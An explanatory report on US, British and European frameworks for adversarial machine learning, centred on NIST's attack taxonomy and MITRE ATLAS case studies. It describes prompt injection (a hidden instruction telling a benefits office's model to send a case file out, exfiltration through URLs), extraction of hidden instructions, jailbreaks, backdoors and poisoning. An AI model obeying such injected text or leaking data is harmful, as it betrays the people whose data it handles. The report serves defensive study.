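# Government threat frameworks for adversarial machine learning and national standards for AI assurance

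## Attacks on machine learning, and what frameworks, standards and assurance are

Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems, and of defences against those attacks. The field grew out of computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists among the field's early results a 2004 demonstration that senders could fool spam filters and a 2006 attack on a program that was learning to recognise internet worms. Governments now use machine learning, for instance to check the identity of people who claim benefits. Several have published threat frameworks (schemes for naming and organising attacks), lists of safeguards, security standards and test programmes for AI. They hope these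 will provide assurance, meaning confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as resistance to a particular attack.

### Why training opens a model to attack

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. An attacker looks for a mistake in them, and a programmer who finds the mistake can correct the line that contains it. A trained model learns its rules from examples instead. Engineers choose a general form of function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm runs examples through the function, measures how wrong the answers are (the loss), and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. A road-sign classifier's answer depends on the photographs it learned from and on how the new photograph compares with them, so it has no line of code about stop signs that a programmer could correct.

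Anyone who can alter a model's training examples can alter its behaviour. An attacker can also manipulate the inputs to a trained model. Hostile inputs to ordinary programs exploit flaws in the code, but a model can fail on an input even when every line of its code is correct. The code and servers can be attacked too, but Vassilev and colleagues leave those attacks to conventional cybersecurity. They also exclude inaccuracy that no attacker caused.

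Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In one experiment, researchers made a classifier misidentify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. In the usual formal statement, the attacker of a model *f* looks for a change δ to an input *x* such that *f*(*x* + δ) differs from *f*(*x*), while keeping the size of δ below a limit ε so that a person notices little or nothing. An attacker who has the parameters can find δ with much the same calculation that trained the model, but changes the pixels to raise the loss instead of changing the parameters to lower it. An attacker without the parameters can send trial inputs and observe the outputs. Recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

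Poisoning is tampering with a model or its training data so that the model later fails or misbehaves. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues wrote "spam" messages containing long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on these messages learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. People switch off a filter that does this too often.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In 2017, Gu and colleagues built BadNets, the first backdoor made by poisoning training data. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels on those images to a class they chose. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class, whatever else the image showed. Such a model can perform normally on images without the patch, so a buyer who checks only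 its ordinary accuracy will not find the backdoor.

Privacy attacks extract information about a model or its training data. Someone who can only query a hospital's model may be able to work out whether a given patient's record was in the training data, and attackers can make generative models reproduce passages of their training text. Attackers can also target the model itself. Researchers trying to get past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint first trained their own model to imitate it, then used what they learned from the imitation against the real one.

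Language models brought a new kind of attack called prompt injection, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a model receives both its instructions and the material it is to work on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Researchers have drawn a forbidden word in ASCII art (a picture made of typed characters) and got a chatbot to give harmful information that it refused to give when they typed the word normally. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material the model reads. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to summarise incoming letters, and one letter contains a line in white type on white paper telling the model to send the case file to an outside address. The caseworker has done nothing wrong and sees nothing odd. The damage depends on what the office has connected the model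 to, and developers now connect models to company databases, web browsers and command lines.

### A threat model in four lines

Few organisations face all of these attacks at once. To decide which ones matter, a security team writes a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do against a given system. Here is a short one for an image classifier in a state unemployment office:

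- The system compares an applicant's live photograph with the one on a driving licence and answers "same person" or "different person", and the state pays or refuses accordingly.
- The attacker wants a wrong "same person", so that the state pays out on a stolen or invented identity.
- The attacker knows nothing about the model's design, parameters or training data, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded.
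- The attacker can put anything in front of the camera and try many times, but cannot reach the training data or the code.

Real attacks have resembled this example. In the second half of 2020 ID.me, a company that ran such checks for several US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool them with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US federal prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had used various wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

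The sensible defence changes if any of these lines changes. On the terms above, the office should spend its money on spotting disguises and limiting repeated attempts, and can leave poisoning aside. If the supplier then decides to retrain the model on applicants' photographs, the fourth line is no longer true, because every applicant now supplies training data. Researchers have already planted backdoors in face recognition models, using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Testers most often make the third line harsher than the facts require, by giving the attacker full knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues defend this as a way to learn how a system performs in the worst case. A classifier that does well against an ignorant attacker can do badly against an informed one, so a vendor's claim that a product is "robust" means very little without a stated threat model.

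### Five kinds of document, and which of them bind

People in the field use the word "framework" loosely, so it is easy to mistake one kind of document for another. The example of the stickers on the road sign helps to tell them apart.

A taxonomy is a set of names and classes. In the NIST taxonomy, the sticker attack is a case of evasion, which has the identifier NISTAML.022. Engineers in different countries can use that label to refer to the same thing. An attack catalogue records attacks that people have carried out or demonstrated, with the steps they took. The best known is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

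A control list sets out safeguards for the defender. Each control is a specified technical or organisational safeguard that a system owner puts in place and an assessor can check. For example, the agency might test every new version of the model on altered signs before release. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a very large general catalogue of controls for computer systems, and an overlay is a set of controls selected from such a catalogue and adapted for one kind of system. A technical standard is a document that a recognised standards body has adopted by an agreed procedure. Its core is a list of requirements definite enough for an assessor to decide whether a product or an organisation meets them. A law creates duties, usually with penalties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of cybersecurity and, where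 appropriate, to address threats including data poisoning and adversarial examples (the altered inputs used in evasion). The Act does not specify details such as how many stickers a sign classifier must withstand.

Only the law is binding in itself. The taxonomy and the catalogue bind nobody, and Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that their document does not "have the force or effect of law". Federal information-security rules require US federal agencies to choose controls from NIST's catalogue of controls, but for a private company that catalogue is advice until a customer writes it into a contract. Standards are also voluntary in principle, though a purchasing department can demand one. In Europe, companies that follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, are presumed to meet the law. A company that ignores the standard must persuade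 the authorities in some other way that it complies, which few companies will want to do. Governments and firms therefore argue hard over the wording of these voluntary documents.

### Assurance, conformity assessment and three ways to check

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets a standard's requirements. It is one source of assurance, but it is limited by what the standard requires. For example, a face-matching system can meet every requirement of a standard that does not cover disguises and still wrongly accept someone wearing a wig.

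Testing, audit and certification are different activities, though sales material tends to conflate them. In a test, somebody runs the system and measures the result. If testers show the unemployment office's classifier 1,000 people in disguise and it wrongly accepts 30, the attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) is 3 per cent for those disguises and those testers. A cleverer disguise may succeed more often. In an audit, somebody compares records and working practice with a set of requirements. An auditor might check whether the office kept a log of who changed the training data and whether anyone read it, without ever attacking the model. In certification, an independent body formally states that the requirements are met, based on tests, audits or both. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate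 for it is evidence about that management, and only weak evidence that the organisation's models resist attack.

Someone then has to assemble the evidence, for example in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Someone also has to decide whether the result is good enough. A named person must accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk left after controls are in place. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable because, they say, the answer depends too heavily on how the system is used.

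### The bodies involved, and a change of name in Washington

A handful of organisations write most of the documents or run the tests:

- NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, standards and voluntary guidance.
- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is NIST's centre for AI testing.
- MITRE runs research centres for the US government and maintains ATLAS.
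- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the British government's technical authority on cybersecurity.
- The AI Security Institute is the British government's body for testing and studying advanced AI.
- ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, writes technical standards and has members well beyond Europe.
- CEN and CENELEC, usually written CEN-CENELEC, are the European committees that draft standards in support of the AI Act.
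- ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, write their AI standards jointly.
- The BSI is Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and has no connection with the British Standards Institution, which uses the same initials.

CAISSI's name reflects a change in US government terminology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and since then US agencies have written "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". In AI research "superintelligence" normally means a system far more capable than any human, but the order has no such threshold. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US medical research funder, uses the existing statutory definition of AI almost word for word: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations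 or decisions for objectives that people have set. That definition covers systems such as the unemployment office's face matcher.

Older documents keep their titles. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts remain unchanged until they are amended. The firm also sees possible problems if federal wording diverges from international standards, which still use "AI". For now, both terms are in use. The day after the order, NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* had its new heading but still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". NIST's page for CAISSI still lists the centre's assessment of a Chinese model under its previous initials, CAISI, for Center for AI Standards and Innovation. New publications follow the order, including the one that NIST announced in *Workshop on SI Incident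 Management* (2026), which deals partly with attacks on such systems. This report uses "AI" except in titles and official names.

Governments and their advisers disagree more about where to focus their efforts than about the attacks themselves. NIST's taxonomists start with a shared vocabulary, so that people who write standards and guides mean the same thing by terms such as "evasion". MITRE's analysts start with a record of real attacks. American officials have mostly extended agencies' existing computer security controls to AI, while British and European officials have chosen to write separate AI standards. Some engineers assume that somebody will fool the model, and design the rest of the system so that a fooled model can do little harm. Government testers attack the models directly and count how often they succeed.

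## A common vocabulary: the NIST taxonomy of attacks

Machine-learning researchers and security engineers do not always use the same words for attacks on models. To a security engineer, someone who steals a model's parameters has breached confidentiality. Researchers in adversarial machine learning usually call the theft a privacy attack, and they use the same term for an attack that reveals whose medical records were in the training data. If a ministry asks two suppliers to test for "privacy attacks", both could meet the request even if one looks only for leaks of personal data and the other only for theft of the model.

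NIST wants to settle the terminology first, and its main work on this is the taxonomy of March 2025, NIST AI 100-2. Vassilev and colleagues aimed to unify the classifications of attacks that other researchers had already published, and they intend the taxonomy to "inform other standards and future practice guides". The taxonomy has to suit several professions. In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, a response to NIST's first attempt at a taxonomy in 2019, staff of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University wrote that resilient machine learning requires good data science, software engineering and cybersecurity.

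### Five dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The taxonomy divides systems into predictive and generative. A predictive system, such as a spam filter or face matcher, sorts or scores things. A generative system produces text, images or other content. The boundary is a little blurred, because a generative language model can also do predictive jobs, such as sorting customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

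The taxonomy's two stages are training and deployment. Poisoning happens in training, while evasion, prompt injection and most privacy attacks happen once the model is in use. A backdoor attack usually involves both stages, because the attacker plants the backdoor in training and triggers it in deployment. Training a generative model takes several steps, often carried out by different organisations. Developers first train a general model on huge amounts of material from the internet, then adjust it using smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples (fine-tuning). Attackers can exploit each step. For instance, some publishers of training data distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

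Capabilities are what an attacker can control. The taxonomy lists six for predictive systems: the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, the source code, the ability to send queries, and "label limit". Label limit is really a restriction, and applies to attackers who can plant training examples but cannot choose their labels. For generative systems, the taxonomy lists four: training data, the model, queries, and "resource control", which means the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it runs.

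The taxonomy also classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. A grey-box attacker might know a model's general design but not its parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, count as white-box.

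In these terms, the threat model for the unemployment office's face matcher describes a predictive system attacked at the deployment stage by someone who controls the input, can make repeated queries and has black-box knowledge. The number of dimensions depends on how they are grouped. Vassilev (2025) counts four in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides for a software security forum, because he combines the type of system with the stage of learning.

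### Goals and identifiers

NIST's classification of attackers' goals starts from an old division in computer security. An availability attack prevents other people from getting timely and reliable service. Examples include the poisoned spam filter of 2008 and energy-latency attacks, which send a model inputs that take unusual amounts of time or electricity to process. An integrity attack makes the system produce an output that suits the attacker, as the stickers on the road sign did.

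Privacy attacks on generative systems can also extract the documents and instructions that a developer has given the model. For some combinations of model and dataset, researchers recovered more than 60 per cent of developers' hidden instructions using a few fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat everything in the conversation so far.

Attackers of generative systems can have a further goal, misuse, which means trying to get around the owner's restrictions on the output. Vassilev and colleagues do not sort misuse by the output the attacker wants, because much the same techniques work for each kind.

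The NIST index has one more heading, supply chain, which describes how an attacker gains access rather than what the attacker wants. For example, a company may download a tampered model and build on it. The attacker may have any of the other goals in the index.

Each attack in the index has an identifier. It begins with "NISTAML", followed by two digits for a heading and a third for the attack. The 2025 index in full, with "NISTAML" left off, is:

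| Heading | Attacks on predictive systems | Attacks on generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (.01) | Model poisoning .011; clean-label poisoning .012; data poisoning .013; energy-latency .014 | Data poisoning .013; indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018 |
| Integrity (.02) | Clean-label poisoning .012; clean-label backdoor .021; evasion .022; backdoor poisoning .023; targeted poisoning .024; black-box evasion .025; model poisoning .026 | Data poisoning .013; indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018; backdoor poisoning .023; targeted poisoning .024; misaligned outputs .027 |
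| Privacy (.03) | Model extraction .031; reconstruction .032; membership inference .033; property inference .034 | Indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018; backdoor poisoning .023; membership inference .033; prompt extraction .035; leaks from user interactions .036; training data attacks .037; data extraction .038; compromising connected resources .039 |
| Misuse (.04) | None | Prompt injection .018 |
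| Supply chain (.05) | Model poisoning .051 | Model poisoning .051 |

In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker cannot choose the labels. Targeted poisoning makes a model fail on a few chosen inputs without affecting its output on others. In property inference, the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records that came from women.

The numbering is irregular. Model poisoning has three numbers, depending on the heading, while data poisoning has the same number under two headings. Indirect prompt injection has an availability number, NISTAML.015, but also appears under integrity and privacy, so the number alone doesn't specify the attacker's goal. Black-box evasion is the only entry whose name indicates what the attacker knows. A test report that uses the identifiers therefore has to state the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge separately.

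The index also omits two numbers that appear in the main text, .016 and .017, both for availability attacks through indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues describe fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals, but give it no identifier. This omission is more serious because anyone who downloads a model with public parameters can try the attack.

### One attack, fully classified

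The letter to the benefits office, in which a line of white type instructs the model to send the case file to an outside address, illustrates the taxonomy. The system is generative, because it writes summaries. The attack happens at the deployment stage, and its goal is a breach of privacy. The sender cannot type into the office's software and never touches the training data, but can post a letter that the model will read, which the taxonomy calls resource control. The sender's knowledge is close to black-box, because the sender only has to guess that a model will read the letter and can send files.

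The technique is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), and the result is the compromise of connected resources (NISTAML.039). NISTAML.039 covers cases in which a model leaks private information from restricted sources it can reach. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that forwards messages to the attacker's inbox. A model that cannot send email may still leak data if it can open web pages. The attacker injects text instructing the model to open a URL on the attacker's server, with the private data included in the URL, and then reads the data in the server's log.

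White type on white paper is a form of "injection hiding", which has no NISTAML number of its own. An attacker can also hide an instruction by encoding it and asking the model to decode it, or by using a short line that directs the model to a web page containing the rest. If the caseworker had typed the instruction, it would have been direct prompt injection (NISTAML.018).

Suppose the hidden line instead told the model to describe the claim as well documented when it was not. The technique would still be .015, but the attacker's goal would be to violate integrity, and the result would be "misaligned outputs" (.027). If the line told the model to carry out a long, pointless task before answering, the attack would be on availability. The office needs to know which of these attacks it is worried about, because the defenses differ. Removing the model's ability to send anything outside would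 stop the case file from leaking, but it would not prevent a false summary, which a caseworker will probably catch only by reading the letter.

Some defences target the injection itself, whatever its purpose. Developers can train a model to rank instructions by how much it should trust their source. They can also filter instructions out of incoming documents, or mark the documents so that the model can distinguish them from its own instructions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no current method protects fully against every technique. They discuss defences and their weaknesses for each main class of attack.

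### Editions from 2019 to 2026

The vocabulary has changed several times. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was a draft by one author from NIST and four from MITRE. In March 2023 NIST replaced it with a new draft by Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST, and accepted comments for more than six months. NIST published the finished edition, labeled 2023, in January 2024, with two more authors from the security company Robust Intelligence.

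The most visible addition in March 2025 was the index of identifiers, which NIST said would promote "efficient and consistent communication" among practitioners. Vassilev's slides suggest that companies could also build products that check compliance against the index, and that universities could use it to plan courses.

The 2025 edition also has a two-paragraph section on agents, which are programs that prompt a model repeatedly, act on its output (for example by running a command) and feed the result back to it. The section describes research on agent security as still at an early stage. The main danger it identifies is that an attacker who hijacks an agent can make it run code or send data out.

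The 2025 edition covers supply-chain attacks more narrowly than the 2023 edition, limiting itself to those that exploit the statistical nature of models. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues included a subsection on deserialisation, a flaw in some file formats that lets a model file run hidden code when someone loads it. Omitting it fits the document's scope, but a company that downloads a model faces both dangers. Vassilev evidently still thought the flaw important, since he warns about it in his 2025 slides and names several common formats, including pickle.

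Some names also changed. The 2023 edition listed "abuse violations" under indirect prompt injection, while the 2025 edition makes "misuse" a separate goal and associates it mainly with direct prompting. A guide that used the "abuse" category in early 2024 was out of date fourteen months later.

Two government researchers became co-authors of the NIST taxonomy in 2025: Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, and Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute. British involvement may help the American vocabulary gain use in other countries.

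On 1 April 2025, NIST replaced the file for the 2025 edition with a version that had updated author affiliations and better descriptions of the figures. On 3 June, it noted an error on the first page of the index, which it plans to correct in a later revision.

NIST published a draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December, so the March 2025 text is still the latest final version. The draft has a new number, SP 2400-102, and now has five authors, including Vassilev, Davies and Hamin. In the bulletin announcing the draft, NIST (2026) describes its focus as attacks on agentic systems. These attacks now have their own index, whereas the March 2025 edition covered agents in two paragraphs.

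The draft also replaces "AI" with "SI", which is awkward for a document meant to provide a common language. Identifiers such as "NISTAML.015" contain neither term, so they may help if the final edition keeps the existing numbers.

Vassilev described the taxonomy in 2025 as "maintained annually", but fourteen months passed between the first two finished editions, and another twenty before the new draft. That is quick for a government publication but slow for people defending agents, who for most of that time had only the taxonomy's two paragraphs on agents to work from.

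### How far agreed names go

Classifying an attack does not show an organisation how likely it is. Vassilev and colleagues put estimates of likelihood outside the scope of the 2023 edition, and in both editions they leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also leave each organisation to balance resistance to attack against accuracy, since a model trained to resist altered inputs may be less accurate on ordinary ones. The benefits office can write "NISTAML.015, NISTAML.039" in its risk register, but it must still decide whether to switch the summaries off.

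Cisco, two of whose employees co-wrote the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, introduced it with figures from a World Economic Forum survey. Two thirds of organisations expected AI to have the largest effect on cybersecurity in the following year, but only 37 per cent had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. Cisco used this gap to argue that organisations need better knowledge of attacks. They seem to need an assessment procedure at least as much, and a taxonomy supplies only a small part of one.

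Another problem is that the taxonomy could reflect what researchers study more than what criminals do. Its categories come from a literature review, conversations with experts and its authors' own research, and are meant to cover the attacks that are "most widely studied and currently effective". They had to be selective, as one preprint server alone had received more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. But researchers choose topics partly because they are new, or easy to run on public data, and criminals have no reason to share those preferences. Parts of the 2025 edition do seem to follow researchers' interests. Clean-label poisoning and clean-label backdoors have separate numbers, a distinction that matters to people who compare attacks in papers and probably less to someone buying a fraud detector. The misuse heading has only one entry. In the section on indirect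 prompt injection, every technique for disrupting a service comes from the same proof-of-concept paper.

The 2025 edition partly addresses this objection with new subsections on real-world evasion and poisoning, which cover cases such as the attempts to fool ID.me's face checks. MITRE's ATLAS goes further in this direction.

Defenders of the taxonomy can reply that lists of safeguards and test results can't be compared without shared names for attacks, wherever the names come from. Suppose one supplier advertises that its assistant resists 95 per cent of prompt injections, and a competitor advertises 80 per cent. The first may have tested only injections typed by users, and the second only instructions hidden in documents. If each had to give the taxonomy's identifier, .018 or .015, a buyer would see that the two figures measure different things. NIST already draws on the taxonomy for its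 AI security control overlays. Its slides for a January 2026 workshop list the taxonomy next to Dioptra, a software platform for testing AI systems (NIST, 2026).

This reply is convincing but incomplete. Including an attack that criminals rarely use does defenders very little harm. Omitting an attack does more, because people who build a control list from the index will tend to leave out whatever it omits, and they will probably leave out fine-tuning circumvention.

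Shared names alone also don't make results comparable. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in AML papers are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. For example, two testers can both report on NISTAML.015 even though one allowed the attacker a single attempt and the other allowed a hundred. They recommend standard benchmarks and a rule that whoever proposes a defence should also try hard to break it.

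The taxonomy could also support automatic compliance checks only in a limited way, because it names attacks but sets no requirements, even though Vassilev's slides call it "a foundational standard." A product could at most check whether a system's owner has a safeguard and a test for each relevant entry. Somebody else would have to decide which safeguards and tests were good enough.

Even a complete index would cover only part of the benefits office's security risks. If a thief uses a stolen password to get into its mail server and takes the same case file, the claimant loses just as much, but the attack has no NISTAML number because conventional attacks are left to other documents. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies of real vulnerabilities which suggest that defenders should consider data, models, software, networks and storage together. An office that used the index as its only security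 checklist would not be following that advice.

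## A record of real attacks: MITRE ATLAS and the evidence from incidents

MITRE's analysts want defenders to look first at what attackers have already done and to spend their money on stopping that. They have practised this approach, which they call "threat-informed defense", for years. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, records how intruders attack ordinary computer networks, and many security teams use it to check which intrusions they would notice. ATLAS applies the same method to systems that contain AI.

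A record of real attacks is useful because no organisation can prepare for every attack that researchers have published. Attackers tend to reuse what works, because inventing new attacks takes time and money, so an attack that succeeded against one benefits office will probably turn up at another. Recording the whole attack also helps defenders find the cheapest step to block. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that companies working with MITRE wanted AI security to have "the same rigor, shared language, and operational focus" that had changed conventional cybersecurity.

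The method needs a good supply of real attacks, however, and for AI the supply is still small.

### How MITRE builds the catalogue

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a public data file with an accompanying website. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting a first foothold in a system. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, including reconnaissance, persistence (keeping the foothold) and exfiltration (getting stolen data out). The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers ways of reaching the model, from sending it queries to standing in front of its camera. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a stand-in copy of the target model and practising on it.

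A technique is a way of achieving a tactic, and some techniques have sub-techniques. "Craft Adversarial Data" has separate sub-techniques for calculating the altered input from the model's parameters and for changing it by hand. The same technique can serve different tactics. One man fooled ID.me's face check (AML.T0015) to gain access, because he had to pass the check to get the money. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks used the same technique to avoid detection when they got malicious network traffic past a detector. Both would count as evasion in NIST's taxonomy.

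Mitigations are safeguards that MITRE suggests against particular techniques. Some are specific to AI, such as combining several different models so that one altered input is less likely to fool them all. Others are ordinary security measures, such as limiting how many queries a user can send. MITRE notes that query limits may do little against an attack that needs few queries, or one that the attacker has prepared on a copy of the model. The mitigations are advice and do not include a pass mark that an assessor could check. Other documents, including MITRE's own SAFE-AI and a US defence guide, use ATLAS to help choose controls.

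Case studies make ATLAS a record of events. Each describes one attack, names the attacker if known, and lists the techniques in order. The website had 13 case studies and 30 techniques when MITRE (2021) launched it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 33 case studies and 66 techniques for September 2025. The number of case studies then doubled in ten months, to 68 by July 2026.

### Tay in four steps

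One of the oldest case studies (AML.CS0009) concerns Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and users of the message board 4chan set out to teach it abuse. MITRE's analysts break the attack into four steps:

1. **AI Model Access.** Anyone on Twitter could send Tay a message, so the attackers needed no special access (AML.T0047).
2. **Initial Access.** Tay used its conversations as training data. By talking to it in a coordinated way, the attackers got their own material into that data, which MITRE classes as a compromise of the data supply chain (AML.T0010.002).
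3. **Persistence.** They sent racist and offensive language over and over, partly through a "repeat after me" function that made Tay say whatever they typed. This is training data poisoning (AML.T0020).
4. **Impact.** Tay began to produce similar language, unprompted, in conversations with people who had nothing to do with the attack (AML.T0031, "Erode AI Model Integrity"). Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of the launch and apologised.

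Some of the labels fit poorly. Few people would call a tweet a supply chain, and "persistence" normally means that an intruder has kept access to a network, but here it means that the poisoning remains in the model after the attacker stops posting.

Still, the breakdown shows defenders where they could intervene. Microsoft could not have blocked the first step without closing the product, but it could have filtered the conversations before Tay learned from them (MITRE's mitigation AML.M0007), removed the "repeat after me" function, or checked Tay's replies before posting them. NIST's index classifies the attack as data poisoning (NISTAML.013) but does not identify these points of intervention.

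### Who runs ATLAS and who contributes

MITRE began the catalogue with Microsoft and other companies in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Much of the recent work has come through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research programme that member companies support. The Center started its Secure AI project in 2024, and Sundar (2025) credits it with a significant expansion of ATLAS.

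Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to the phase that ended in April 2026. Five are banks: Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. Several others, including CrowdStrike and Fortinet, sell security products. The list includes Microsoft but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any government agency that runs a benefits system. Outsiders can also propose entries.

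This membership is useful because banks and security firms see many attacks, but it may tilt the catalogue towards the problems of large companies. Some contributors also sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have little reason to tell MITRE that a threat is minor. Zenity, for example, sells security for AI agents and worked with MITRE on techniques for attacking them. That does not make its techniques wrong, and Microsoft fixed a flaw that Zenity's researchers found in one of its agent products.

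### Agents, faster releases and levels of evidence

Most changes to ATLAS since autumn 2025 concern agents. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, the work with Zenity added 14 techniques, and ATLAS had 84 techniques by November 2025. Later additions deal with the tools that agents use. An attacker can publish a useful tool, wait for people to connect their agents to it, and then change it. In 2025, an attacker did this with a counterfeit of a tool for the email service Postmark. Once it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a version that secretly copied every outgoing email to their own address.

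MITRE has also added mitigations for agents. These include limiting an agent's permissions, separating its components, requiring a person to approve actions with serious consequences, and restricting the agent's use of tools once it has read untrusted material. The last would suit the benefits office, whose summarising model reads letters from strangers.

ATLAS now has monthly releases, and MITRE has produced its first "Rapid Response Report", a quick analysis of a new incident or method of attack. The pace has improved for some entries. Between 25 January and 3 February 2026, researchers demonstrated four attacks on OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that runs on the user's own devices, and MITRE had case studies of all four by 6 February. Crimes can take much longer to be added. Storm-2139, a group that sold ways around the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services, was operating in December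 2024. Microsoft wrote publicly about its legal action the following month, but MITRE did not add the case until June 2026.

The change that matters most for the argument about evidence is a label called "technique maturity", which users of the website can filter by. It has three levels:

- "Feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting.
- "Demonstrated" means that somebody has made it work against a realistic system, for example in a red-team exercise, where a friendly team plays the attacker.
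- "Realized" means that a real attacker has used it in an actual incident.

A security team with a small budget can therefore look only at the techniques marked "Realized". Of the methods MITRE lists for crafting altered inputs, only modifying the input by hand has that label. Calculating the change from the model's parameters is "Demonstrated", as are the methods that rely on repeated queries or practice on a stand-in model. Working out from a model's answers whether someone's record was in its training data is still only "Feasible", although researchers have studied it for years and NIST gives it its own identifier.

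The labels need care because they depend on how MITRE's analysts sort each case. For example, the sub-technique "Physical Countermeasures" is labelled "Demonstrated", even though its definition includes disguises and a man went to prison for using wigs to get past ID.me. An office that excluded "Demonstrated" entries would lose the one closest to its own problem.

### Eighteen incidents and fifty exercises

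MITRE labels each case study an "incident" or an "exercise". In the July 2026 release, 18 of the 68 are incidents and 50 are exercises, nearly all of them run by security researchers, academics or companies' red teams.

The share of ATLAS case studies that describe real incidents has not risen. Ten of the first 33 are incidents, as are eight of the 35 that MITRE has added since September 2025. ATLAS is growing quickly, but most of the additions are demonstrations.

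The 18 incidents are also a mixed group. The last column of the table below is a judgement about whether each attack counts as adversarial machine learning. "No" means the attacker used conventional methods, or used AI as a tool against somebody else.

| Year | Incident | Attacker, according to MITRE | Exploited a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Users taught the chatbot Tay to post abuse | 4chan users | Yes |
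| 2020 | Someone flooded the malware-sharing site VirusTotal with mutated samples | Unknown | Yes |
| 2020 | A hijacked camera feed fooled a Shanghai tax office's face check | Two individuals | Yes |
| 2020 | Wigs and forged licences fooled ID.me | One individual | Yes |
| 2022 | Phishing pages with altered logos fooled part of a detector | Unknown | Yes |
| 2024 | Criminals sold a deepfake tool for passing identity checks | ProKYC | Yes |
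| 2024 | A group sold ways around safeguards on Microsoft's AI services | Storm-2139 | Yes |
| 2025 | Malware carried text meant to mislead AI malware analysts | Unknown | Yes |
| 2026 | Three AI companies used mass queries to copy abilities of Anthropic's Claude | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Yes |
| 2020 | A misconfiguration exposed Clearview AI's private code | Researchers at spiderSilk | No |
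| 2022 | A counterfeit package stole data from users of PyTorch, a machine-learning library | Unknown | No |
| 2023 | Intruders took over exposed computers running AI workloads | Unknown | No |
| 2024 | Thieves used stolen cloud credentials to resell access to language models | Unknown | No |
| 2025 | Someone hid malware in model files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | Unknown | No |
| 2025 | Spies sent commands to their malware through an OpenAI service | Unknown | No |
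| 2025 | Malware used a language model to write its commands | APT28, a Russian state-backed group | No |
| 2025 | Someone put a destructive prompt into Amazon's coding extension | A GitHub user | No |
| 2025 | A counterfeit Postmark tool copied users' emails | Unknown | No |

Some rows are hard to classify, such as Storm-2139, which relied on stolen credentials as well as on tricking the models. But on any reasonable count, only about half of the incidents, and so roughly one in eight of all case studies, are real cases of adversarial machine learning.

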